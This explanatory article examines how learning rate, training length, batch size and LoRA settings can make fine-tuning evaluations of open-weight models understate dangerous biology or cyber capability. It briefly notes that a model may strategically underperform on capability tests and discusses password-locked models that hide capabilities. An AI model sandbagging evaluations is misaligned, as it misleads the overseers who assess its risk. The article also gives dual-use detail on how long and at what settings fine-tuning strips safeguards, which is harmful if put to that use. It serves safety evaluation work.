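# How Hyperparameter Choices Lead Fine-Tuning Tests to Underestimate Dangerous Capability

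## How a fine-tuning test can understate what a model can do

Fine-tuning elicitation means training an existing AI model further to find out how capable it can become in a given domain. Assessors use it mainly on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Anyone can download such a model, run it on their own hardware and train it further. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at NYU, compares an open-weight model to a helper that people take home and use as they like. Assessors are most concerned with domains where a capable model could help someone do serious harm, especially biology and cybersecurity.

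The test has to come before release because no developer can recall published weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a company can patch or withdraw a model it serves from its own computers, but nobody can reliably stop people from using and sharing copies they already have. They add that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions fine-tuned to disable the safeguards. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, describes removing the safeguards from several open-weight models as trivial and low-cost.

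A test of the model exactly as released therefore leaves out most of what a malicious user could do with it, but few developers go much further. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and found that only one family met all four of the evaluation practices the paper proposes.

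Even when an assessor fine-tunes the model, its score depends on how well she trained it, so a badly trained model can look safe.

### One test from start to finish

Suppose an assessor wants to know whether further training could bring a new open-weight model to expert level at troubleshooting laboratory work. She first collects a few thousand questions with good answers. She will train the model on most of them and keep the rest as a validation set for choosing between versions of the model. She also keeps a final test separate from both sets. This is usually a proxy benchmark, a safer test (often multiple-choice questions) that stands in for the dangerous capability, since nobody can responsibly measure that capability directly.

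Next she picks a configuration, which is a complete set of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training rather than learned from the data. The one that matters most often is the learning rate, which scales how far the weights move at each training step. A step is one update of the weights on one batch, a group of examples processed together, and an epoch is one pass through the whole training set. With 2,000 examples and a batch of 20, an epoch takes 100 steps. She also chooses between full-weight training, which updates all the weights, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, using much less memory. Finally, she picks a seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the data.

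No assessor varies every training setting. *TamperBench* (2026), a benchmark for safety under fine-tuning and other tampering, uses the same settings for three things in all its fine-tuning attacks: the number of training examples (1,350), the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes) and the maximum text length. It searches over a list of other hyperparameters.

At each step of training, the program computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the desired answers in the batch, and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers it. Every so often it saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the current weights. The last checkpoint may not be the best, because a model that trains for too long on the same questions may start to memorise them and do worse on new ones. The assessor therefore scores the checkpoints on the validation set and keeps the one that scores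 best. A trial is one training run and its evaluation, and a tuning search is a planned series of trials meant to find the best-scoring configuration.

Finally, she runs the chosen checkpoint on the proxy benchmark and compares its score with a risk threshold she fixed in advance. The threshold is often based on human performance. For one test of laboratory troubleshooting, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) uses 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts with PhDs. A score above the threshold does not show that the model could bring about an attack, since getting information out of a model is, as Guerra says, one small step on a long pathway. But an underestimate matters a good deal, because a score below the threshold may well count as a reason to release the model.

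### The measured maximum as a lower bound

What exactly is the assessor trying to measure? *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines the target of capability elicitation by reference to the attacker: it is the score that represents the model's full capabilities, given about as much fine-tuning, prompting and computation as a motivated bad actor would put in. For hyperparameters this comes to a maximum. Hold the data, the training method and the prompting fixed. Let λ stand for a configuration, seed included, let C(λ) be the true score that the model reaches after training under λ, and let Λ(B) be the set of all configurations that an attacker with budget B could afford. The quantity wanted is

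C\* = max C(λ), over every λ in Λ(B).

The assessor tries only a finite set of configurations, T. The most she can learn from them is

C(T) = max C(λ), over every λ in T.

If every configuration in T also belongs to Λ(B), then C(T) ≤ C\*, because the largest value in part of a set cannot exceed the largest value in the whole. The difference between C\* and C(T), which may be zero, is how much the test understates C\* because of under-tuning, meaning that it tried too few configurations or chose them badly. This difference is most worrying when the threshold lies between C(T) and C\*.

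The inequality holds for true scores, but the assessor sees only measured ones. A benchmark has a limited number of questions, so each score is noisy, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. This can push the published figure above C(T), and even above C\*. The figure can also be too low, because the checkpoint that scores highest on the validation set may not be the best one the assessor trained. The condition about T can also fail. A developer with private training software and a very large budget may try things that no likely attacker could, and the test may then overstate the risk from such an attacker.

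*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* observes that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance at a task, and that nobody has clearly defined how much elicitation is enough. The highest reachable score therefore has a settled meaning only under a budget B that limits what the attacker can spend, and the assessor has to guess that limit.

A hypothetical example shows how much the result can depend on the configuration. The proxy benchmark has 1,000 four-option questions, so guessing scores 25%. The threshold is 60%, and the model scores 48% before fine-tuning. Every run uses the same data, prompt and seed.

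| Configuration | Learning rate | Epochs | Score | Against the 60% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | very low | 1 | 51% | under |
| B | moderate | 3 | 66% | over |
| C | very high | 3 | 27% | under |

B shows that the model can pass the threshold, but an assessor who ran only A would report that fine-tuning added three points and left the model well short of it. One who ran only C would find a model barely better than guessing, because the updates were large enough to wreck what the model already knew. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) notes that badly chosen hyperparameters, or training far past the best stopping point, can leave a model with less predictive structure than it started with.

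Error bars would not have shown the assessor who ran A that 51% understated what the model could do. They reflect only chance variation in which questions the benchmark contains, not the effect of trying other configurations. With 1,000 questions, the 95% interval around 51% is about three points either way, so 60% would have seemed ruled out.

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's capability evaluation as a lower bound, which a third party with more compute or better methods can exceed. It asks developers to report their results as lower bounds and include the test conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim without those conditions is only a claim about a testing configuration.

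### Why a failed run is weaker evidence

The asymmetry between B and the other two runs applies to fine-tuning tests in general. One good run is enough to show that a model can reach a threshold, provided that the score is not a fluke and the test questions did not leak into the training data. A failed run rules out only one configuration, so an assessor would need to know about every configuration within the attacker's means to show that the model cannot reach the threshold.

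A failed fine-tuning run is evidence that a model lacks a capability, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely the run was to succeed if the model was capable. Suppose an assessor starts with a 50% estimate that the model can reach the threshold. Suppose also that, with a hastily chosen configuration, a capable model would pass 30% of the time and an incapable one would pass 1% of the time because of noise. A pass then raises her estimate to 97%, but a fail lowers it only to 41%. If she instead tunes carefully enough that a capable model would pass 90% of the time, a fail lowers her estimate from 50% to 9%. Both failed tests could produce the same score, so a reader who doesn't know how well the model was tuned cannot tell how far to trust the result.

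### Other causes of a low score

Under-tuning is one of several reasons a fine-tuned model may score lower than it could, and better hyperparameters will not fix the others.

Poor data is perhaps the most familiar reason a fine-tuning test can understate what a model can do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt and Roger, 2024) found that fine-tuning is effective at bringing out hidden capabilities but may be unreliable without high-quality demonstrations, for instance when the model is better at the task than the people who write the examples. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) lists small and patchy training sets among the reasons its fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss may fall short of the model's maximum capability, along with simple tools and gaps in background knowledge that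 more pretraining might fill.

The training method can also be wrong for the task. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate worked answers, while reinforcement learning rewards successful attempts, and a skill that improves with one method may improve little with the other. The prompt, the number of attempts, and access to a browser or terminal during the test can matter more than the model does. *Frontier Lag* cites work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which changing the elicitation made a much larger difference than changing the model version on certain multi-step tasks.

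Refusals produce the most misleading scores, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that does not know the answer. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 on a set of long-form biology questions only because it refused to answer them. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* also mentions that a model may strategically underperform on tests meant to characterise it. This possibility is more troubling because it is harder to spot.

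An assessor can isolate under-tuning by holding all of these fixed and changing only the hyperparameters. If the score moves by more than noise would explain, tuning was part of the problem. She can count refusals directly. But she can never completely separate tuning from the other factors, because the best learning rate for one dataset or method may be wrong for another, so she may need to tune again after fixing the data. Published tests are hard to compare for the same reason. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, tried to compare its fine-tuning attacks with earlier ones, but they differed in models, data, batch size and hyperparameters all at once.

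### Restored behaviour and added skill

Fine-tuning can raise a dangerous-capability score in two ways. It can restore behaviour that a developer suppressed, such as answering questions that safety training taught the model to refuse, or it can add domain skill the model lacked.

Greenblatt and Roger showed that fine-tuning can restore a capability that a model already has but hides. They trained models to hide certain capabilities unless the prompt contained a password, then fine-tuned them without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough to restore a capability fully, and training on one locked capability could unlock others too.

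From outside, a hidden capability may look just like a missing one. Donoway and colleagues stress that both can start from the same score before training, and that both can improve with more data. They propose to tell them apart by how much information the training has to write into the weights. Their measure, excess description length, goes through the n training examples in order and adds up

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L),

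where ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the finished model's average loss on new examples. A large total means that training put a lot of generally useful structure into the weights. A latent capability may need very little.

But the measure depends on the training algorithm, which by their definition includes the learning rate and every other hyperparameter that affects the updates, so under-tuning can make it misleading. If the learning rate is close to zero, the loss hardly changes, each ℓᵢ is on average about equal to L, and the total is near zero whether the capability was latent or absent.

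The amount of fine-tuning needed to undo a safeguard varies widely. Casper and colleagues estimate that a few dozen steps regularly undo ordinary safety training and "unlearning" (training meant to erase knowledge), while the most resistant methods of this kind withstand several hundred steps when outsiders attack them. Removing the relevant material before pretraining, so that the model never learns it, provides longer resistance. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) report that a 6.9-billion-parameter language model from *Deep Ignorance* resisted up to 10,000 steps. An assessor who chose a run length based on studies of refusal removal could stop after a twentieth of the training that such a model needs, and report a low score in good faith.

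Maiwald and colleagues' own experiments suggest that model size also matters. They trained protein models without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing sequences. The two smallest models had caught up on viral language modelling by the first checkpoint the team scored. Larger models needed more data, and the largest, at 3 billion parameters, took between 12 and 20 hours on a single high-end chip. That still cost less than 80 US dollars, so adding skill need not be expensive, at least where suitable data is public. The team tested only full-weight training, and their scores are proxies for capability and do not measure harm.

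Much of the evidence on hyperparameters comes from restoration, specifically from attempts to strip safeguards. It shows that settings can determine whether an attack works, but the difference in training length is a reason to doubt that the same settings are good for teaching a model something new. A single test may combine restoration and new learning. Wallace and colleagues, for example, attribute their gains in biology partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater skill. An assessor who first trains away the refusals, scores that version, and only then trains on the domain can at least see how much of the rise comes from each.

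## Learning rate and length of training

A learning rate that is too low or too high can produce a low score. What counts as too low or too high depends on the number of training steps, so an assessor has to choose the learning rate and the number of steps together.

### Rates that are too low or too high

At a very low learning rate, the model barely changes. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) treats a rate of zero as the limiting case, in which the model learns nothing and forgets nothing. An assessor who trains at a rate close to zero gets roughly the released model's score. The run finishes without errors and the loss may fall a little, so she has no obvious reason to suspect the learning rate.

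At a very high rate training can diverge, meaning that the loss climbs instead of falling. A model with a single weight w shows why. Suppose the loss is ½hw², where h measures how sharply the loss curves, so that the best value of w is 0. The slope at w is hw, and a plain gradient step with learning rate η gives

new w = w − ηhw = (1 − ηh)w.

If η is below 2/h, the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, and w shrinks towards 0. If η is above 2/h, every step overshoots 0 and leaves w further from it than before. With h = 100 the limit is 0.02, and at η = 0.03 the factor is −2, so w's distance from 0 doubles at every step. A real model has a different curvature in each direction, and the largest curvature sets the limit. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) caution that there is no definitive proof that language models behave like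 this, partly because their optimizers adjust the step size for each weight.

A high learning rate can also damage a model's general abilities while the training loss looks normal, which makes the damage harder to notice than divergence. Rofin and colleagues trained four open models of about a billion parameters each on conversation data, at a range of learning rates, and tracked their average score on six tests of general ability. Among checkpoints with the same training loss, those trained at higher rates had lost more general ability. Even a biology benchmark requires a model to read questions, follow instructions and reason, so this damage could lower the model's score with nothing unusual in the training curve.

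*Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) reports three outcomes from one sweep of learning rates: almost no adaptation, useful gains, and worse performance on both the new task and older abilities. Sensitivity to the rate depended on the model and the task, and the paper does not identify a rate that is safe in all cases.

Two fine-tuning runs can score about the same on the new task but differ a lot in how much they damage the model's older abilities. Joshi and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B to choose the right software tools. A configuration with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points below a more aggressive one on the new task, a difference of one question on a 97-question test, but 9.27 points above it on a suite of older abilities. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions, one configuration also beat the aggressive one on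 the new task, with essentially no loss elsewhere.

An assessor should not, however, copy her learning rate from research on forgetting. Joshi and colleagues choose configurations by adding the gain on the new task to the change in older abilities, which include refusing harmful requests. This penalises a configuration for losing refusals, a loss that an attacker would welcome. The assessor should choose by the score on her own validation questions, which may favour a higher rate than a developer would want for a product.

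### How far a run can move the weights

Most people fine-tune language models with Adam or a close relative of it. For each weight, this optimizer keeps a running average m of recent gradients (the slopes of the loss) and a running average v of their squares. Its step is

change in w = −η × m / √v,

apart from a correction early in the run and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the gradient keeps the same size and sign, m equals the gradient and √v equals its size, so the ratio is 1 or −1 and the weight moves by exactly η. If the sign keeps flipping, m stays near zero and the weight moves less. The learning rate is therefore roughly the furthest a weight moves in one step, whether its gradient is large or small. This is a rule of thumb, since with the usual settings a sudden jump in the gradient can briefly triple the step.

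A weight can move by at most about Nη over N steps at a constant learning rate η. Suppose the assessor has 2,048 examples and trains for one epoch in batches of 32, which takes 64 steps. At a learning rate of 0.000001 (1e-6), a weight can move by at most about 6.4e-5. At 1e-4, it can move by up to about 6.4e-3. Weights in a language model are typically around 0.02, so the lower rate changes such a weight by at most about 0.3%, and the higher rate by up to about 32%. The table gives this limit for longer runs, as a percentage of a weight of 0.02.

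| Learning rate | 64 steps | 640 steps | 6,400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-6 | 0.3% | 3% | 32% |
| 1e-5 | 3% | 32% | 320% |
| 1e-4 | 32% | 320% | 3,200% |

Real weights move much less than this, because gradients change direction. If the direction were random at each step, the distance would grow with the square root of the number of steps, and 64 steps would move a weight about 8η from its starting point instead of 64η.

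The table can show that a run had little chance of working, as is probably true of 64 steps at 1e-6, but not that a configuration will work. Small changes to billions of weights can still add up, particularly when the training only has to restore a capability the model already has.

Rounding can make a low learning rate even less effective. Some programs store the weights only in bfloat16, a compact number format in which values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. Rounding erases an update of 0.000001 to such a weight, however many times the program repeats it. Keeping a more precise copy of the weights during training prevents this, so evaluators have reason to check for one before attributing a flat result to the model.

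### Trading learning rate against steps

Three combinations in the table have the same 32% limit: 64 steps at 1e-4, 640 steps at 1e-5, and 6,400 steps at 1e-6. So the best learning rate in a short run is not a reliable guide to the best one in a long run. A rate of 1e-5 may look useless after 64 steps and be the best choice after 640. If the assessor compares rates in short runs to save money and then uses the best one in a run ten times as long, that rate will probably be too high.

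Rofin and colleagues found evidence that such combinations are not interchangeable either. They looked at individual updates in the first 100 steps of a run, and tested the model at points between the weights before and after each update. At each point they measured the loss and the drift, meaning how far the model's internal representations had turned away from those of the original model. Drift grew roughly in proportion to the length of the step, while the loss fell by less and less. If a step of length α lowers the loss by aα − bα² and causes a drift of cα, then the drift for each unit of improvement is

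c / (a − bα),

which rises with α. Many small steps can therefore reach the same training loss as a few large ones while disturbing less of what the model already knew.

This favours a lower rate combined with a longer run, if the assessor has enough computing power. With a lower rate but no extra training, the model would again barely change. The experiments used small models and conversation data, so it is uncertain how much a biology or cybersecurity score would rise.

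Machine-learning researchers already worry about poor tuning when they compare training methods. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a rival method at five or six learning rates, between 2e-5 and 3e-4, for each combination of model and dataset before concluding that the rival was weaker than its own method. It varied only the learning rate, though, so a different number of epochs might still have helped the rival.

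### Warmup, decay and batch size

Training programs rarely hold the learning rate constant. Warmup raises it from near zero to its peak over the first part of the run. On Adam's first step, after the correction mentioned above, m equals the gradient and v equals its square, so nearly every weight moves by a full η based on a single batch. Warmup keeps these early moves small until the running averages settle, and it usually allows a higher peak rate.

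*Deep Ignorance* found that warmup stabilised training and slightly improved the results in one set of fine-tuning attacks. Warmup also helped to defeat TAR, a defence that trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks.

Decay lowers the rate again after the peak. A common version, the cosine schedule, lowers it to zero along half a cosine wave. The rates at all N steps add up to about Nη/2, where η is the peak, compared with Nη at a constant rate. A run with cosine decay therefore has about half the upper limit on movement, and its best peak is often higher. An assessor who takes a rate from a study that held it constant and uses it as the peak of a decaying schedule may undertrain the model without realising it. The choice of schedule seems to matter less than tuning the peak to suit it. Rofin and colleagues used a constant rate after warmup, citing earlier work in which this did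 about as well as cosine decay.

Decay also affects how to interpret checkpoints. A checkpoint saved halfway through a cosine schedule differs from the final model of a run half as long, because the learning rate is still half its peak. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, avoided this problem by training every configuration separately, with its own warmup and decay.

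Batch size affects the best learning rate too. A larger batch averages the gradient over more examples, which makes it less noisy, so the model can safely take larger steps. A common rule of thumb for Adam is to scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. But if the number of epochs stays fixed, a larger batch also means fewer steps. Under this rule, going from a batch of 8 to a batch of 32 doubles the learning rate and cuts the number of steps to a quarter, which halves the upper limit on how far the weights can move. Joshi and colleagues point out that small batches can be preferable at low learning rates because they allow enough small steps to learn the task.

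### When a model has had more pretraining

An assessor who starts from a learning rate that worked on the previous version of a model can go wrong if the developer pretrained the new version on much more text. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a well-known recommendation of about 20 tokens (fragments of words) per parameter with Llama-3-8B, which was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

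"Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune" took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each to follow instructions, using the best learning rate for each. Before fine-tuning, more pretraining always gave a better model. After fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and overall it was no better than one pretrained on 1.5 trillion. The larger OLMo-7B did not show this effect at up to 3 trillion tokens.

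Springer and colleagues' explanation is that longer pretraining makes the weights more sensitive to change. In much smaller models that they pretrained themselves, adding the same amount of random noise to the weights did more damage after longer pretraining, as did fine-tuning at the same learning rate. A lower rate can compensate, but it may stop the model from learning the new task well. The effect in practice depends on how quickly the best rate falls as pretraining gets longer.

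Rofin and colleagues attribute the sensitivity to the decay of the learning rate during pretraining, which leaves the model in a region where the loss is more sharply curved. The final rate cannot fully explain it, because Springer and colleagues let the rate fall to zero in all their small models and still found that longer training made them more sensitive. Either way, a learning rate that suited an older model may be too high for a new one of the same size, so the assessor should include lower rates in her search. If a heavily pretrained model still improves little after careful tuning, part of the difficulty may lie in the model itself, and an attacker would face it too.

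### Epochs, overfitting and the best checkpoint

The number of steps follows from three other choices:

steps = (examples ÷ batch size, rounded up) × epochs.

The assessor with 2,048 examples trained for 64 steps, using one epoch and batches of 32. With three epochs and batches of 8, she would have trained for 768 steps on the same data, twelve times as many. A published number of epochs is therefore little help in judging the length of a run without the number of examples and the batch size.

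Training for too many epochs causes the model to memorise its training data (overfitting), which can make the last checkpoint worse than an earlier one. The usual warning sign is rising validation loss. But validation accuracy can improve even while the loss rises, because loss depends on how confident the model is, while accuracy depends only on which answer it ranks first.

Accuracy and loss can rise together, as in a hypothetical test of ten multiple-choice questions. An early checkpoint gives the correct answer a probability of 45% on six questions, enough to rank it first, and 30% on the other four, where it ranks a wrong answer higher. Its accuracy is 60% and its average loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer) is 0.96. A later checkpoint gives the correct answer a probability of 95% on eight questions and 0.1% on two. Its accuracy is higher, at 80%,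 but so is its loss, at 1.42, because the two confident mistakes add so much to the average.

Loss and accuracy can also disagree on long written answers, because loss measures how well the model predicts the exact words of a reference answer, while accuracy usually depends only on the conclusion. A model that reaches the right conclusion through different reasoning from the reference answer has a high loss.

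Kopiczko and colleagues found a case of this when they trained three open models on long worked solutions, whose reasoning can run to thousands of tokens before the answer. Every run in the table below had 51,200 updates with a batch size of one, and only the balance between new and repeated examples changed. The scores are averages over two sets of competition mathematics problems and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

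| Epochs | Different examples | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8% | 36.2% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

For Olmo3-7B, validation loss rose substantially as the number of epochs increased, while accuracy improved. An assessor who chose the number of epochs by validation loss would have chosen too few and reported a score far below what the model could reach. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest watching the share of words in the training answers that the model predicts correctly, because the gains levelled off once this share was close to 100%. After that point, more epochs made the smallest model much worse, so the assessor still has to check accuracy.

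Much of the improvement from longer training came from models finishing more of their answers. On GPQA, Olmo3-7B completed 31% of its answers within the length limit after one epoch and 99% after 16 epochs. Its accuracy on completed answers hardly changed, going from 43% to 41%, but its overall score rose from 13% to 40%. The answers it completed after one epoch may have been to easier questions, so this does not prove that it could have solved the rest. Still, assessors should count unfinished answers separately, as they would count refusals, before concluding that a model lacks the skill.

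Kopiczko and colleagues chose the learning rate for each model using the run with one epoch, then kept it for all the others. This makes the benefit of repetition more convincing, because the runs with repeated data did better even at a rate chosen for the one-epoch run. It also makes the later decline harder to interpret, since a lower rate might have suited 128 epochs better.

The best training length also depends on the quality of the data. When Kopiczko and colleagues trained on mathematics solutions written by a very small model, increasing the number of updates from 6,400 to 25,600 lowered the best average pass rate (the share of problems solved in at least one of several attempts) from 54.0% to 49.5%. With solutions from a larger model, the same increase raised it from 55.0% to 66.6%.

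It is less clear that heavy repetition would help teach a model dangerous knowledge it lacks. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the model already has, and repeating 400 examples cannot supply facts that none of them contain. An assessor who wants to add knowledge probably needs broad data as well as several passes through it. Kopiczko and colleagues also list earlier training projects that used from 2 to 15 epochs, and observe that developers usually report the number as a detail of the recipe, without testing alternatives. Common practice is therefore weak evidence that a particular number is enough.

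### How long published attacks have run

The *Deep Ignorance* team ran unusually long fine-tuning attacks on its models, including the ones it had pretrained on filtered data. The attacks used scientific text that serves as a proxy for dangerous material. With 80,000 training examples, two epochs and batches of 16, the length comes to

80,000 × 2 / 16 = 10,000 steps.

Each example could hold up to 2,048 tokens, so 10,000 steps could cover at most 328 million tokens. The team reports 305 million. One attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips.

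The team attacked each model four times, twice with full-weight training and twice with LoRA, at a learning rate of 2e-5. Mixing in ordinary encyclopedia text did not make the attacks stronger. The filtered models resisted every attack, unlike models with safeguards added after pretraining.

A control experiment helps explain the difference. The team repeated the training with encyclopedia text alone, which contains little of the missing biology. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful topics, but did not raise the filtered models' scores. If a score recovers after training on unrelated text, the model probably had the knowledge already.

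Too little weight movement is an unlikely explanation for the filtered models' resistance to full-weight training, since 10,000 steps at a constant learning rate of 2e-5 could move a weight by up to 0.2, ten times its typical size. The LoRA attacks are weaker evidence of resistance, because LoRA usually works best at a higher learning rate than full-weight training. The published curves also average the four attacks, but a worst-case estimate needs the strongest one. The team describes its results as a lower bound on the worst case and expects that other attacks could do better.

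The team also does not claim that 10,000 steps is a lot. Someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands more at little extra cost. The team thinks good training data may be a bigger obstacle, noting that the proxy datasets and their tests cost more than 200,000 US dollars to make.

Most earlier attacks were far shorter. The *Deep Ignorance* paper lists the longest run, largest batch and largest training set in each of ten earlier studies that used fine-tuning to bring out dual-use biology knowledge in models of at least a billion parameters. Grouped by length, they look like this:

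| Longest run | Number of studies | Different examples | Largest batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 20 steps | 4 | 2 to 128 | 2 to 64 |
| 398 to 1,000 steps | 3 | 1,273 to 54,258 | 32 to 128 |
| 1,470 to 3,000 steps | 3 | 628 to 1,000 | 1 to 4 |
| 10,000 steps (*Deep Ignorance*) | 1 | 80,000 | 16 |

Step counts alone are a poor measure of how demanding these attacks were. The study with 3,000 steps used a batch size of one, so its model processed 3,000 examples. Another study stopped at 500 steps but used batches of up to 128, so its model processed up to 64,000. Some of the longer runs also repeated small datasets many times. One trained on 628 examples in batches of four for 1,570 steps, which is ten epochs.

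The list gives the length of each run, not the number of steps the attack needed to succeed, and some researchers deliberately trained for longer than necessary. It also omits the learning rates, so a reader cannot work out how far any of these attacks could have moved the weights. A safeguard that survived 500 steps at a very low rate may have faced a weaker attack than one that survived 50 steps at a suitable rate.

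### Scoring the model throughout the run

A single score at the end of a run can miss the point at which the model was most capable. *TAMPERTEST* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) introduces a framework that scores a model before an attack and after every 100 steps, up to step 500. In the paper's example, a model that stays safe for 400 steps before its safeguards collapse is much more resistant than one that fails at step 50, but the two may look identical at the end.

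At each step t, TamperTest combines two measurements:

TRS(t) = safety(t) × capability(t).

Safety is the share of biology proxy questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The tamper resistance integral is the area under this curve over the whole attack. A model scores well only if it keeps getting the proxy questions wrong while staying accurate on the general benchmarks.

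Across eleven models, Dahlgren and Muhamed found that safety and capability did not decline steadily and sometimes recovered for a while. This is a good reason to look at more than the final checkpoint. Some of these changes may be noise, because they used only 100 questions per benchmark, which gives a 95% interval of about ten points either way at 50% accuracy.

Their result for a model defended with TAR shows why an assessor should also track general ability. Over the attack, the model's capability averaged 0.144 and its safety 0.917, which means that it answered only about 8% of the proxy questions correctly, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Most likely the model had largely stopped giving answers that the scoring program could read. The proxy score alone would have made this broken model look exceptionally safe. An assessor who sees this in her own run should lower the learning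 rate or change the training method, rather than count the low score as evidence that the capability is absent.

Dahlgren and Muhamed describe their measure as stable across attack configurations. They tested four kinds of training data and, on one model, batch sizes of eight and four, which gave values of 0.314 and 0.292. But they kept the learning rate at 2e-5 and the training length at 500 steps, so they did not show that the measure is stable across the two settings most likely to matter.

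The area under the curve suits a developer comparing safeguards, because it reflects how many training steps each safeguard withstands. An attacker can keep the most capable checkpoint, so an assessor should report the peak score. If the validation score is still rising at the last checkpoint, the assessor probably stopped training too early and should rerun it for longer.

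## Low-rank adapters versus full-weight training

LoRA uses less memory than full-weight training, but an assessor who uses it may measure a lower score. The adapters may be too small to store what the model needs to learn from the training data, which limits the best score LoRA can reach. Or the assessor may have used a learning rate that suits full-weight training but not LoRA, which makes LoRA look worse than it is. Published comparisons contain clear cases of both problems.

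### How LoRA changes a weight matrix

Most of a language model's weights are in large matrices. LoRA freezes each matrix W that it adapts and adds a trained correction:

W' = W + (α/r)BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k. The rank r limits how complex the correction BA can be. At rank 1, every row of the correction is a multiple of one pattern, while at rank 16 every row is a mixture of 16 patterns. Training normally starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly as released until the first update.

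For a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16, LoRA trains

16 × (4096 + 4096) = 131,072 numbers,

against 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 for full-weight training, or about 0.8%. The share grows in proportion to the rank and reaches 12.5% at rank 256.

LoRA multiplies its correction by α/r, where r is the rank. Some researchers fix α, often at 32, and others set it to twice the rank. At rank 16, both conventions give a multiplier of 2. At rank 256, a fixed α of 32 gives 0.125, while α = 2r still gives 2, so the same learning rate produces much larger changes under the second convention. A published LoRA learning rate is therefore hard to reuse without knowing the rank and α used with it.

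The assessor also chooses which matrices receive adapters. Each layer of a typical language model has attention matrices, which let the model draw on other words in the text, and MLP matrices, which process each position separately and contain most of the weights. Early LoRA work adapted only the attention matrices, but this is a poor choice.

### When LoRA has a lower ceiling

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, supplied much of the early evidence that LoRA can perform worse than full-weight training. They trained Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023, on programming and on mathematics. For each subject, they did separate training runs on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text and on a much smaller set of questions with answers. They searched thoroughly for each method's best learning rate, so poor rates are unlikely to explain the results. The table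 gives the best scores for LoRA at rank 256, the highest they tried, and for full-weight training.

| Training data | Tokens in the data | LoRA, rank 256 | Full-weight training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, raw text | 20 billion | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Mathematics, raw text | 14.7 billion | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Programming, questions and answers | 73 million | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 103 million | 63.4% | 64.2% |

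With raw text, LoRA scored below full-weight training at every rank, and the gap grew with more data. A nine-point gap like the one in mathematics could easily leave a model's score below a risk threshold that it would reach with full-weight training. With questions and answers, rank 256 closed or nearly closed the gap, but the lower ranks that people commonly use did not always do so. After four epochs of programming questions, LoRA scored 35.8% at rank 16 and 41.7% at rank 64.

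Biderman and colleagues also found that the changes full-weight training makes to a matrix had a rank 10 to 100 times that of a typical LoRA adapter. This may explain part of the shortfall.

In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines published *LoRA Without Regret*, which examined when LoRA matches full-weight training. The team fine-tuned Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on an instruction dataset and a dataset of worked reasoning. They tried ranks from 1 to 512 and searched for the best learning rate in every condition. In supervised training, high-rank LoRA and full-weight training had nearly the same learning curves. Lower-rank adapters followed the same curve at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, apparently because they had run out of capacity.

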